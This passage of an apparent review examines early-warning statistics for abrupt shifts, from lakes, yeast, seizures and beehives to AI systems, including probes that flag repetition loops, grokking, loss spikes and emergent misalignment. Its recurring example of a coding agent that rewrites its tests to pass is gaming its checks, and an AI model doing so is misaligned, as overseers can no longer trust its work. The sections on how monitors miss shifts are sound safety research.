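An operator who studies only the logs of past incidents makes the same mistake. Suppose variance rose before 15 of 20 incidents in which a coding agent started rewriting its tests. That count may be high partly because the operator selected only logs that end in an incident. Experiments with replicates avoid this problem because the researchers choose the runs before they know which will collapse. The operator could start 200 copies of the agent, let failed attempts build up in half of them, and count how many of the 200 show rising indicators, whether or not they later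 rewrite their tests.

### When shifts are rare

Most of an alarm's warnings can be false even when its error rates are known. Suppose an operator checks a coding agent's trace in 20 separate windows per job over 1,000 jobs, and one window in 200 comes just before a shift in behaviour. If the alarm detects 80% of coming shifts and also goes off in 10% of the other windows, it will correctly warn of about 80 shifts and raise about 1,990 false alarms.

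Of the 20,000 windows, 100 precede a shift, and the alarm sounds in 80 of them. It also sounds in 1,990 of the other 19,900. Only 80 of 2,070 alarms are right, or about 4%, and the operator gets about two false alarms per job. In general, if a share π of windows precedes a shift, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are right is

πd/(πd + (1 − π)f)

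For half of the alarms to be right, only 80 can be false, so f must fall to 80/19,900, or about 0.4%. A higher trigger value would lower f, but it would also lower d. On the ROC curve for 200 measurements per window, half of the alarms are right only when f is about 0.17%, and the alarm then catches about a third of the shifts.

An alarm that is right 4% of the time can still be worth having if responding takes little time or effort. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) points out that designing a warning system requires some confidence about the benefits and drawbacks of acting and of not acting, and that these often differ between groups of people. In this example, acting on every alarm is worthwhile if the damage prevented by a correct response is more than 26 times the loss caused by each response. Saving a copy of the agent's files might meet that condition, but stopping the job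 for an hour probably would not.

The operator can also use a simple alarm to decide when to run a more demanding test, such as disturbing copies of the agent and timing their recovery. If that test detects 80% of coming shifts and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, it confirms 64 of the 80 correct alarms and about 100 of the 1,990 false ones. The share of alarms that are correct rises from 4% to 39%. This assumes the two methods make unrelated errors, but a longer context that slows recovery without weakening any habit could mislead both.

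### Many checks on one job

A false-alarm rate also has to state what it counts. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows that a 5% rate for each check becomes 40% for a task with ten independent checks, since

1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40

If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent checks have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Checks on overlapping windows are not independent, so their combined rate is harder to predict. For ten checks, it can be between 5% and 50%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) avoids the problem by defining the false-alarm risk for a whole sequence, as the chance that an alarm sounds at any step when nothing is wrong. For an agent, the natural sequence to use is usually a whole job, because a person who investigates an alarm normally has to look at all of it.

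Gao also gives the smallest number of uneventful cases that can support a threshold. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest indicator value seen in m independent jobs without a shift. The threshold is too low if every one of those jobs happened to stay below the level that a share α of such jobs exceeds. The probability of this is (1 − α)^m. To keep it below δ, the operator needs

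m ≥ log δ/log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, limiting the false-alarm rate to 5% requires m = 59 jobs, 1% requires 299, and 0.4% requires 748. These job counts limit only false alarms and don't show how many shifts the alarm will catch. Gao describes a monitor with an AUC of 0.92 that detected none of 38 unsafe cases when its threshold was set for 5% false alarms.

### Warnings before a language model starts to loop

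*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) proposes PREWARN, a method for testing alarms that takes timing into account. PREWARN separates three tasks. In response classification, a monitor judges a finished response. In failure detection, it sounds an alarm once the failure is under way. In early warning, it sounds an alarm before the failure begins, while there is still time to prevent it.

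They applied PREWARN to repetition loops, in which a language model keeps repeating a phrase or pattern until it reaches its length limit. Three open models, Apertus 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, each wrote ten responses to 3,630 prompts, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Another language model marked where each loop began, and people checked its labels in the test data. Between 3% and 9% of the main test responses ended in a loop.

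The main monitors were linear probes, which calculate a score at every token from a weighted sum of the model's activations at one layer. De Negri and colleagues trained the probes on labelled loops to give high scores starting 256 tokens before a loop began. A plain probe uses the model's activations unchanged. An adapted probe adds small trainable parts to a second copy of the model, which makes the signs of a loop easier to detect but requires extra computation.

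Each monitor's threshold was the lowest value at which at most 5% of the healthy responses in a separate group raised any alarm. The thresholds were then kept fixed for the test, and the false-alarm rate on the main test responses stayed close to 5%.

The next table shows how often the first alarm came before the onset in looping responses that raised one. The baseline is random alarms, which flag tokens by chance at the same false-alarm rate. The untrained rules measured repetition in the text, the model's confidence in its words, or the length of the response. The table gives the best of these rules that caught at least 90% of loops.

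| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Best untrained rule | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| Plain probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Adapted probe | 72% | 58% | 39% |
| Median first alarm, plain probe | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |
| Median first alarm, adapted probe | 232 tokens before | 182 tokens before | 44 tokens after |

On Apertus and Llama, the probes usually warned of a loop before it began, with a median lead of 137 to 232 tokens. On Mistral they caught 99% of the loops, but mostly after the onset, which was too late for an early warning. The untrained rules barely did better than random alarms on any of the models. Repetition becomes visible in the text, and the model's confidence rises, only after the first cycle of the loop.

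AUC would not have revealed these differences. It was above 0.99 for every probe in the table, and also for a rule that can never give a warning because it waits for the response to reach the length limit. De Negri and colleagues also altered each response's scores in two ways that left the highest score, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the first alarm came before the onset in about 95% of loops when they shuffled the scores, but in only 1% or 2% when they kept just the highest score.

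The lead also depended heavily on the permitted false-alarm rate. The table shows the median first alarm of the plain probe.

| Permitted false-alarm rate | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38 tokens after | 250 tokens after | 300 tokens after |
| 5% | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |
| 10% | 253 tokens before | 368 tokens before | 57 tokens after |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the typical alarm came too late on all three models, and the adapted probes were also late. At 5%, false alarms still outnumber real warnings. Of 1,000 Apertus responses like those in the main test, about 32 would end in a loop. The plain probe would give a warning before 21 of those and raise about 54 false alarms. Requiring 16 or 64 high scores in a row, with the threshold lowered to keep false alarms at 5%, did not produce earlier warnings.

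The results on Apertus and Llama may also partly reflect response length. Loops in these models usually began after a healthy response would have ended, so a probe could do fairly well by tracking how long the response had run. The plain probes also gave less warning on prompts from two sources absent from training. The share of first alarms that came before the onset dropped to 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral.

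None of the monitors used the variance or autocorrelation of a trace, so the study doesn't show whether recovery slows before a loop. Loops are a reasonable place to look for this slowing. De Negri and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the more often a sentence appears in the context, the more likely a model is to write it again. This is the same kind of positive feedback that keeps a lake murky, and the repetition already in the context could be the driver. But the response is often only a few thousand tokens long, which leaves little time to measure a gradual approach to a loop.

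### A checklist for an alarm on an agent

Someone who wants to know whether an alarm on an agent is useful can check the following.

1. Are the onsets marked? For the coding agent, the onset might be the first time it rewrites a test to make it pass, provided it does not go back to its usual work. People should mark the onsets without seeing the indicator. An onset marked too late makes late alarms look like warnings. In ten Apertus responses, the language model had placed the onset 380 to 1,250 tokens later than the human reviewer did.

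2. Does the test include runs with no shift? These should involve the same kind of work and last as long as the runs that shift, or the alarm may only be measuring length. There should be at least 59 independent runs for a 5% false-alarm rate, and many more for a lower one. Anyone choosing runs because of how they ended should expect the bias that Boettiger and Hastings described.

3. Did the operator fix the threshold beforehand? The same applies to the window length, the smoothing and the choice of trace. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) sets its threshold using only healthy runs that are separate from the test data. The operator should then measure the false-alarm rate on new runs, because it may not carry over. In one of Gao's tests, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 19% to 20%.

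4. Is the lead time longer than the time needed to act? If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a lead of 137 tokens lasts less than three seconds. Software could stop the response in that time, but a person could not review it. A median can also hide many late alarms, so it is better to report the share of shifts for which the alarm came early enough. The lead should run from the alarm to the onset. De Negri and colleagues note that *PrefixGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents, measures it to the end of the run, by which time the failure may have been under way for a while. Asking the agent itself may not help, since *BAGEN* (2026) found that agents mostly recognised a doomed task only in the last fifth of the run.

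5. Does the alarm do better than a simple trend in the mean? For two coding agents that share a program, this could be the share of conflicts they ignore. Both alarms need the same false-alarm rate and the same runs for a fair comparison. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, a falling average temperature identified collapsing colonies slightly better than variance or autocorrelation did.

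6. Does it do better than a trained probe? A probe needs examples of the failure, and the training data for PREWARN contained between 567 and 1,668 loops per model. Variance and autocorrelation need no such examples, so they might be useful for a kind of shift that nobody has recorded before. To test this, a developer can leave one kind of shift out of the probe's training data, then compare both alarms on that kind at the same false-alarm rate.

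## How the warnings have done in lakes, patients, beehives and conversations

The clearest tests are experiments in which researchers deliberately push a system towards collapse and keep similar systems stable for comparison. Several use small organisms, which multiply fast enough that a whole collapse takes only days or months.

### Water fleas and yeast

Drake and Griffen (2010), in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, let conditions worsen for some laboratory populations of water fleas and kept others in a constant environment. Four indicators showed signs of the approaching bifurcation as early as 110 days, or about eight generations, before it. Without the constant populations as a standard, fluctuations from before the decline began obscured the signals.

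The water fleas probably went through a transcritical bifurcation, in which a population shrinks smoothly to zero. In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) used yeast to test the abrupt kind, a saddle-node bifurcation. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside the cell, so neighbouring cells share the resulting sugars. At medium densities, each cell therefore multiplies about 40% faster than in a sparse population.

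Once a day, Dai and colleagues moved a small fraction of each population into fresh sucrose and discarded the rest. At a dilution factor of 750, they carried over one cell in 750. The driver in this experiment was the dilution factor, which acts as a death rate. At each of eight dilution factors, they started populations at many densities and watched which ones survived. This gave them the stable density and the critical density below which a population died out. The two moved closer together as the dilution factor rose, and above about 1,600 every population collapsed. Few other studies of living systems have measured where the bifurcation lies instead of inferring it from a model.

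They then followed at least 46 populations for five days at each setting. Near the bifurcation, the standard deviation of the density more than doubled, and the time over which fluctuations stayed correlated rose from less than two days to more than a week. With one measurement a day, this corresponds to a rise in lag-one autocorrelation from below 0.61 to above 0.87. Most of the change came close to the bifurcation, as the formulas for a saddle-node predict. The standard deviation began to grow substantially at a dilution factor of about 1,000, and the correlation time only above 1,200. Skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that other researchers had proposed as a warning sign, showed no consistent change.

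Dai and colleagues also exposed populations to salty water for a day. Those at low dilution factors recovered, while those at higher ones died out. Slower recovery therefore went together with a smaller basin of attraction, which is why recovery speed is worth measuring.

This is strong evidence that a living system slows down before a saddle-node, but weaker evidence that the slowing can give a warning in real time. The researchers held the dilution factor fixed while they measured and compared dozens of replicate populations at each setting, whereas someone watching a fishery has only one system and a driver that keeps changing. In later experiments with the same kind of yeast, variation and autocorrelation also rose while the death rate slowly increased or nutrients slowly ran down, though how well they worked as warnings depended on the environment.

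### Experiments on whole lakes

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested the method on an entire lake. The six-acre Peter Lake was full of small fish that ate water fleas. Over three years, the researchers gradually added largemouth bass, which eat small fish. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, automatic equipment took readings every five minutes, and nearby Paul Lake served as a control. Seekell (2023), who worked on the experiment, calls the intended shift a trophic cascade, in which a change at the top of a food web spreads to the levels below.

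Warning signals appeared in Peter Lake more than a year before the food web had finished changing. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* places the signals during the reorganisation of the food web, so the warning before the change began was shorter and may have been zero. The experiment also had only one treated lake and one control, so a signal that appeared in only one of them could still have come from some other difference between the lakes.

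In 2017 Michael Pace and colleagues went further and acted on an alarm. They slowly fertilised one lake to cause a bloom of cyanobacteria, fertilised a second continuously and left a third unfertilised. When the indicators in the first lake crossed limits set in advance, the researchers stopped adding nutrients. The algae there soon fell to about the level of the unfertilised lake, while the second lake had a large bloom. The alarm therefore came early enough to be useful, but the experiment does not show whether a simpler one, such as one based on the amount of algae, would have worked as well.

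Results from ordinary monitoring data have been much less encouraging. In 2023 Duncan O'Brien and colleagues re-analysed plankton records from lakes around the world and found few shifts that looked like the crossing of a bifurcation. Most indicators predicted abrupt changes no better than chance, and the results depended heavily on how the team processed the data.

The experiments differ from these records in ways that all favour the indicators. Carpenter and Pace chose a driver that was likely to cause a shift, changed it slowly and sampled very often. In a monitored lake, several drivers may change at once, samples are usually further apart, and an abrupt change in the plankton may be unrelated to a loss of stability.

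### Epileptic seizures

Seizures are a natural test of these warnings because they begin suddenly and patients have them repeatedly. Two large studies of recordings from inside the skull reached opposite conclusions.

*No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz, 2019) compared the hours before each seizure with the rest of the recording, leaving out the hour after a seizure began. To allow for chance, it repeated the comparison with 19 random shuffles of each patient's seizure times. A recording site passed if the indicator separated the real pre-seizure periods from the rest better than it did for any of the shuffles.

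Of 1,647 sites, 235 passed the test for autocorrelation and 190 passed the test for variance. About 80 would pass each test by chance. But at most of the sites that passed, the indicators were lower before seizures, which suggests faster recovery. After further checks, only two or three of the 28 patients still showed signs of slowing, at 1% to 2% of their sites.

*Critical slowing down as a biomarker for seizure susceptibility* (Maturana, Meisel and colleagues, 2020) used data from a trial of an implanted seizure-warning device. Variance and autocorrelation rose and fell in cycles. Every patient had a strong daily cycle, and many also had longer ones, averaging about ten days. Seizures tended to come at a particular point in these cycles, usually while the indicators were rising.

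| | Wilkat and colleagues | Maturana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 14 |
| Seizures | 105 | 2,871 |
| Average recording per patient | 3 days | 518 days |
| Comparison | The last 0.5 to 4 hours before a seizure against other times | The point in the indicator's cycle at which seizures occur |
| Result | No clear slowing | Seizures cluster at certain points in the cycle |

The length of the recordings probably explains much of the disagreement, because three days of data are too few to show a ten-day cycle. Maturana and colleagues also note that signals from implanted electrodes are unstable in the first weeks after surgery, which is when hospitals make short recordings.

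The two studies do agree that both indicators have strong daily rhythms. Wilkat and colleagues also found that changes faster than four hours contributed very little. They think the sleep-wake cycle could hide slowing before a seizure. It could also create the appearance of slowing, if seizures are more common at a time of day when the indicators rise anyway.

Maturana's group used the cycles to forecast seizures. For each patient, a program learned from past seizures when in the cycles seizures were more likely, and labelled each moment as low, medium or high risk. It combined autocorrelation and variance with the rate of spikes, brief bursts of abnormal activity that doctors already use as a sign of epilepsy. When the program used only past data, 77% of seizures came during high-risk periods, which took up 9% of the time, or about two hours a day. A random forecaster would have predicted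 about 10%. Forecasts were better with autocorrelation and variance than with spikes alone.

This forecast is impressive, but it is weaker evidence for critical slowing down than it seems. The program did not need the indicators to rise before a seizure. In four of the patients, most seizures came while autocorrelation and variance were falling, and the program could learn that pattern too. The indicators may have helped mainly by tracking where the patient was in a cycle. Maturana and colleagues think the longer rhythms account for most of the improvement over earlier forecasts.

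They also looked for slowing close to each seizure. In 13 of the 14 patients, they saw changes near the onset that fit a critical transition, typically a short peak in autocorrelation followed by a sharp drop. In most of these patients, the peak came just as the seizure was starting, too late to be of much use. In nine patients, a slower rise over tens of minutes to hours preceded the first seizure of a cluster.

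Disturbing the brain and timing its recovery could help settle the question. *Active probing to highlight approaching transitions to ictal states* tested this in a computer model of brain tissue, where responses to small stimuli became more variable and more autocorrelated as the model approached a seizure. The paper also describes an experiment on slices of real brain tissue in which responses grew larger and recovery took longer. *On brain stimulation in epilepsy* says doctors have hardly explored this use of stimulation in patients.

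### Relapse into depression

Depression research also has promising early results and unclear later ones. In 2014 Ingrid van de Leemput and colleagues analysed records in which people rated their emotions several times a day. People whose emotions had higher variance and autocorrelation were more likely to become depressed later or, if already depressed, to recover. Two years later, Marieke Wichers and colleagues followed one man as he gradually lowered his antidepressant dose. Both indicators rose before his symptoms returned.

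Neither result shows how well an alarm would perform. The first compares different people, and some people's moods may last longer than others' throughout their lives. The second follows one person over time, as an alarm would have to, but a single relapse isn't enough to estimate a false-alarm rate. Later studies of individual patients have had mixed results, and the indicators have also risen in people who had no sudden change in symptoms.

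### Ten beehives

In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues first used three published models to ask whether a honeybee colony's recovery from disturbances should slow before it collapses. In the simplest model, eggs become hive bees, hive bees become foragers, and foragers die at a certain rate. The other two add food stores and extra deaths among young bees. All three have a transcritical bifurcation. As the death rate rises, the colony shrinks and recovers more slowly, until it disappears at a critical rate.

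To find out how much data a beekeeper would need to see this, Proverbio and colleagues simulated the simplest model at ten death rates, from 0.25 per day up to 0.35, just below the critical value. With 10,000 days of data (more than 27 years) at each death rate, both indicators rose as expected. The trend became statistically significant once the records were about 1,600 days long, as long as measurements were less than 100 days apart. With 365 days of data, no sampling rate produced a lasting significant trend, even ten measurements a day.

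The problem is larger than the figure of 1,600 days suggests, because the comparison used a separate record of that length for each of the ten death rates, or nearly 44 years of data in total.

The model's recovery times explain why a year is so short. At the lowest death rate, the equations give a recovery time of about 75 days, and at the highest about three and a half years. A record of one year therefore covers five recovery times at best. (The paper reports much faster recovery, equivalent to 13 days at the lowest death rate and 18 at the highest, but these figures do not fit its equations and parameters.)

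The last stage used real hives in northern Italy in 2018. Five colonies received no treatment against *Varroa*, a parasitic mite, and four died. Five treated colonies 4 km away all survived. Bees keep their hive at about 35 °C in summer, so a weakening colony may fail to maintain that temperature. A probe in each hive recorded the temperature every 20 minutes from August to November.

The table shows the AUC of each indicator, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

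| Trend | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the dying colonies, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy ones. The mean separated the two groups slightly better, which makes sense because a colony shrinks as it approaches a transcritical bifurcation. Ten hives are too few to be sure of this ranking. If each colony counts once, an AUC based on four deaths and six survivals has a standard error of about 0.2, so even 0.66 could easily be due to chance.

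Proverbio and colleagues also worked out when an alarm based on the mean would have sounded. They chose the trigger value that worked best on these same hives, which should make the alarm look better than it would on others. With readings every 20 minutes, it sounded in all ten hives. With daily averages, it sounded in two of the four colonies that died and all six that survived. They suggest that an imperfect warning a few weeks ahead could still be useful to a beekeeper, but an alarm that sounds in every hive doesn't show which colony needs help.

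Temperature was also a poor stand-in for the colony's health. In some hives it stayed steady while the number of bees fell, and in others it dropped while the colony was stable or growing. The noise was mostly red, and some sudden jumps in the indicators came when someone handled the sensors. It would have been better to track the colony itself, but counting the bees meant opening the hive and inspecting every comb, so the researchers did it only about once a month.

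### Students who stop practising

People working through a long series of tasks resemble an AI agent more than a beehive does. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (Saqr, López-Pernas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.67 million answers from 9,401 students who used an online mathematics program in Germany and the Netherlands. The students stopped before finishing their practice, after an average of 178 questions. The trace was each student's score on a question minus the average score of all students on that question, which corrects for difficulty.

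The researchers computed six indicators for each student, starting with the first 50 questions and adding one at a time. They counted a warning when an indicator moved more than two standard deviations from its earlier average, in the direction expected near a shift, for two or more questions in a row. By this rule, 88.2% of the students had at least one warning before they stopped. Autocorrelation alone flagged 51.7%, and the standard deviation alone flagged 50.5%.

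The paper describes its data as coming from students who dropped out, so these detection rates can't show how often the same rule would flag a student who kept going. That could happen often, because six indicators and well over 100 questions give a stable student many chances to cross the threshold at least once. The six indicators are also not independent. The return rate is one minus the autocorrelation, so the two always flag the same students.

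Saqr and colleagues emphasise that 77.7% of the warnings came in the second half of a student's record. However, the first 50 questions could not produce a warning, and they make up more than a quarter of an average record. If warnings were spread evenly over the remaining questions, about 69% would fall in the second half. The last quarter also had slightly fewer warnings than the third (37.9% against 39.7%), whereas an approaching bifurcation should produce the most warnings at the end.

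For 14.5% of students, all the warnings came in the first half of their record. The paper says these students did not drop out, which contradicts its description of the data. It argues that most of these warnings were still real because the student's average score changed by at least 25% afterwards in more than three quarters of cases. But the scores are differences from an average and lie close to zero, so a tiny change can be a large percentage. Only 29% of the changes were statistically significant, and scores went up more often than down.

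A better test would apply the same rule to students who finished their practice, matched for the number of questions. A company running such a program could probably do this easily with records of this size.

### Conversations that turn hostile

The study of online conversations does have a comparison group. Litchiowong, whose softmax model describes how two people stop repairing misunderstandings, tested the idea on 652 discussions between Wikipedia editors, each at least ten turns long. In 389, someone eventually made a personal attack. The other 263 stayed civil.

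Litchiowong tracked several measures from turn to turn, including how few words two successive messages shared and a language classifier's estimate of how likely a message was to be conciliatory. Another measure, affective meaning divergence, was the difference between the emotions that the two speakers attached to the same words. For each measure, Litchiowong calculated the variance and autocorrelation in five-turn windows and used Kendall's tau to summarise their trends over the last five turns before the attack, or before the end of a civil conversation.

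| Indicator | Average tau before an attack | Average tau in civil conversations | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the difference in vocabulary | −0.33 | −0.13 | 0.36 |
| Autocorrelation of the difference in vocabulary | 0.08 | −0.06 | 0.29 |
| Variance of the difference in emotional meaning | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0.26 |
| Variance of conciliatory messages | −0.13 | −0.01 | 0.20 |
| Variance of toxicity | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

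The effect size is the difference between the two groups divided by the spread within them. All the differences except the one in toxicity are statistically significant, but they are small. If one conversation were drawn at random from each group, the one that ends in an attack would have the more extreme trend about 60% of the time with an effect size of 0.36, and about 56% of the time with an effect size of 0.20.

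A bigger problem is that the theory predicts rising variance before an attack, but the three variances with a significant difference between the groups fell in both, and fell faster before an attack. An alarm set to sound when variance rises would have sounded more often in the civil conversations. Litchiowong proposes that variance peaks before the collapse and then drops as the conversation settles into its new state. If so, the shift had already happened by the time of these measurements, and the attack was a late result of it. Only the autocorrelation of vocabulary changed as the theory predicts, rising slightly before attacks and falling slightly in civil conversations.

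Moving the five-turn period earlier makes the signals disappear quickly. With a shift of one turn, the difference in conciliatory messages was no longer significant, and the difference in emotional meaning was significant only before correcting for the number of tests. With a shift of two turns, both differences had disappeared.

The measure of emotional meaning could not have worked as a live warning in any case. To estimate what a speaker feels about a word, it averages all the speaker's messages in the conversation that use the word in a similar context, including those sent after the moment being measured. The reading for turn 8 may therefore depend on what someone writes in turn 12. The measures of vocabulary and conciliatory messages do not have this problem.

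Litchiowong also trained a classifier to predict attacks from the first 60% of each conversation, which is closer to a real forecast. The classifier had an AUC of 0.55 when it used the toxicity of the messages, their sentiment and the difference in vocabulary. Adding the trend in the autocorrelation of sentiment raised this to 0.62, and adding the indicators for conciliatory messages raised it to 0.63. The indicators therefore added some information beyond the tone of the messages, although Litchiowong agrees that an AUC of 0.63 is too low for forecasting individual conversations. Adding the measure of emotional meaning did not improve the result.

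The signals were weaker in a second set of 1,169 conversations from a Reddit debating forum. The differences in emotional meaning and conciliatory messages were no longer significant, and the largest effect size for any indicator was 0.16. Conversations there tend to be shorter, and the sign of a breakdown was a moderator's removal of a comment, which is less clear than a personal attack. Litchiowong expected a weaker signal under these conditions, but accepts that the Wikipedia result may not hold elsewhere.

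## What tests on AI systems have found

Most studies that look for early signs of change in neural networks track a quantity such as how a network's activations are spread out or how many actions an agent takes, and check whether it shifts before the change. Such a quantity may predict the change well, but that isn't evidence of critical slowing down. Testing for slowing requires measuring variance, autocorrelation or the recovery rate before the onset, which few studies have done.

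Most of the evidence comes from training, when a network's weights change at every step, so it applies most directly to deployed agents that keep learning. In an agent with fixed weights, a disturbance can persist only through the context and memory, so a warning sign that works in training may not exist. The PREWARN study of repetition loops and Kaplanski's experiments with inserted passages examined models in use, but neither tracked critical slowing down before a shift.

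### Delayed generalisation

A small network learning to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97 may memorise its training examples within a few hundred steps. It may still fail on new examples for thousands more steps before its accuracy on them suddenly jumps. Researchers call this delayed generalisation, or grokking. It is a convenient test case because the change has a clear onset and a training run takes only minutes.

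Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, trained ten small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on this task. The networks memorised their examples after about 500 steps and generalised after 14,360 on average. Every 200 steps, the researchers recorded the activations just before the output layer for 512 examples and measured how evenly they varied in different directions. If p_k is the share of the total variance along the kth principal component, and d is the number of components, the normalised spectral entropy is

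H = −(Σ p_k log p_k)/log d

It is 1 if the variance is the same in every direction and 0 if all of it lies in one. H fell from about 0.78 early in training to about 0.61 when the networks generalised. Truong and colleagues fitted a formula for the time left:

remaining steps = 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

The formula explains about half of the variation in the remaining time (R² = 0.54). Its forecasts first came within 20% of the correct step an average of 12,370 steps in advance.

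This lead overstates the forecast's value. In an average run, 12,370 steps before the onset is about step 2,000, when the formula gives an H of 0.77, almost the same as at the start. The forecast at that point is therefore little more than the average time that other runs took. An operator also would not know that the forecast had come within 20% until the run was over. The 95% interval for a single run is about 6,000 steps either way.

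Just before the onset of generalisation, the forecasts were off by an average of 3.2%. A simple forecast that generalisation was about to happen would have been more accurate. With a check every 200 steps, it would have been off by at most 1.4% in an average run.

Truong and colleagues also tested a more direct warning, a fall in H of more than 0.05 within five checks. This fall came before generalisation in all ten runs, by 1,020 steps on average. On a second task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the networks generalised after only 4,380 steps on average, and the same rule gave a warning in five of ten runs.

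All ten of the main runs generalised, so they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. Some false alarms would certainly occur, because entropy also fell in a simpler type of network that never generalised. The distance of H from its threshold predicted the remaining time much better than the size of the weights did, with an R² of 0.51 against 0.07. But any quantity that falls steadily during training partly tracks the number of steps already completed, and the comparison left out that number, which is the simplest predictor.

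The researchers then mixed a tenth of another example's activations into each example's own. This kept the entropy from falling and delayed generalisation by about 5,000 steps. The fall in entropy may therefore help cause generalisation, although the mixing could also have slowed learning in other ways.

In Truong and colleagues' formula, entropy (H) falls faster as it approaches the threshold, although they describe the formula as consistent with critical slowing down. Starting 0.1 above the threshold, H takes about 3,700 steps to fall the first 0.05 and about 1,700 to fall the rest. More importantly, the formula describes a trend in the average level of entropy, not recovery from a disturbance. A test for slowing would have to subtract that trend and check whether the remaining fluctuations grew larger and lasted longer.

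In another study, Karlov and Kravatskiy applied their method, which estimates how many independent quantities are needed to describe a time series, to the size of a network's weights. With 24 of 26 settings, the estimate dipped more deeply around the time of generalisation in every network that generalised than in any that did not. After they removed a straight-line trend from each window of the series, none of the 26 settings separated the two groups. The dip came from the weights drifting, which can happen without any change in stability.

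### Spikes in the training loss

Training normally lowers a network's loss, which measures how wrong its outputs are, but sometimes the loss suddenly jumps. Karlov and Kravatskiy tested many possible warnings of these spikes, including the two standard indicators of slowing, on small transformers learning addition with remainders. They chose each rule and its threshold on one set of runs, then tested it on 16 new runs, each with 8,000 updates to the weights.

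A spike began when the average loss over the next ten updates was at least ten times the recent median loss. This threshold was higher if the loss had been fluctuating widely. A warning counted if it came in the 500 updates before a spike began. The test runs contained 23 spikes.

| Rule | Quantity recorded | Spikes foreseen | False alarms per 10,000 updates | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag-one autocorrelation, trend removed | Size of the weights | 23 | 2.34 | 0.951 |
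| Lowest recent value | Loss | 23 | 2.34 | 0.946 |
| Roughness | Loss | 23 | 2.44 | 0.960 |
| Estimated number of independent quantities | Loss | 22 | 2.44 | 0.949 |
| Standard deviation, trend removed | Loss | 22 | 2.44 | 0.923 |

These are good results for an early warning. The tiny false-alarm rates still amounted to 22 or 23 false alarms in the test runs, about one for each spike, so about half of the alarms were right. Random alarms would have been right about one time in eight, because the periods that counted as advance warning made up roughly an eighth of the time.

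The roughness rule is closely related to autocorrelation. Roughness is the standard deviation of the changes from one update to the next, divided by the standard deviation of the series itself (both use the logarithm of the loss). In a stationary series with lag-one autocorrelation ρ, it equals

√(2(1 − ρ))

The rule raises an alarm when roughness is low, which means that autocorrelation is high. For example, a roughness of 0.3 corresponds to an autocorrelation of 0.955. However, the rule does not remove trends, so a steadily drifting loss can also trigger the alarm because it is smooth.

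Recovery could plausibly slow before a spike. Suppose a network is in a valley with curvature h, and each update moves it downhill by the slope times a learning rate η. Each update then multiplies the network's deviation from the valley bottom by 1 − ηh. Once ηh exceeds 1, the network overshoots the bottom at every update, and at ηh = 2 the overshooting no longer dies away. Just before that point, recovery is very slow, but the deviation keeps switching sides, so its autocorrelation approaches −1. The loss depends on the square of the deviation, which has no sign, so the autocorrelation of the loss approaches 1. With ηh = 1.9, the autocorrelation would be −0.9 for the deviation and 0.81 for the loss. The networks in the experiment used a more complicated update rule, so they may behave differently.

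The experiment does not show that this happened. The search for rules could treat either a rise or a fall in a statistic as the warning, so the perfect score for autocorrelation doesn't establish that autocorrelation rose. Nobody disturbed the networks to measure their recovery. A rule based on the lowest recent loss, which contains no information about fluctuations, also predicted every spike with the same number of false alarms, so computing autocorrelation would not give a developer any advantage in preventing spikes here.

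Autocorrelation also failed at a related task, detecting changes after they had happened. Karlov and Kravatskiy deliberately changed the training of an image classifier, for example by freezing most of its layers. The autocorrelation rule detected none of 28 large changes, while a rule based on the typical size of step-to-step changes detected all 28 without a false alarm. These changes were sudden and came from outside, so there was no reason to expect slowing before them, but the result shows how much an alarm's usefulness depends on the kind of change.

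### Behaviour changes during fine-tuning

A language model fine-tuned (trained further) on examples that are harmful in one narrow way, such as bad medical advice, can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, Arnold and Lörch (2025) tracked this during fine-tuning and found that the gradient norm, a measure of how strongly the training examples push on the model's weights, peaked before the model's behaviour changed.

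A peak in the gradient norm can be identified only after the norm has started to fall, which shortens the warning time. Gradient norms also peak for other reasons, so the alarm would need testing on fine-tuning runs with harmless data. The norm measures how strongly training pushes on the weights, not how quickly the model recovers from a disturbance. A developer could test for slowing by saving the model at several points before the peak, briefly training copies on a few contrary examples, and measuring how long the effect lasts.

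Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a small language model that learned to answer questions by searching and reading, with rewards for good answers. In four unsuccessful runs, Verma reports, the number of search-and-read steps per question rose sharply about 15 training steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests treating 1.5 times the usual number as an alarm, as a rule of thumb.

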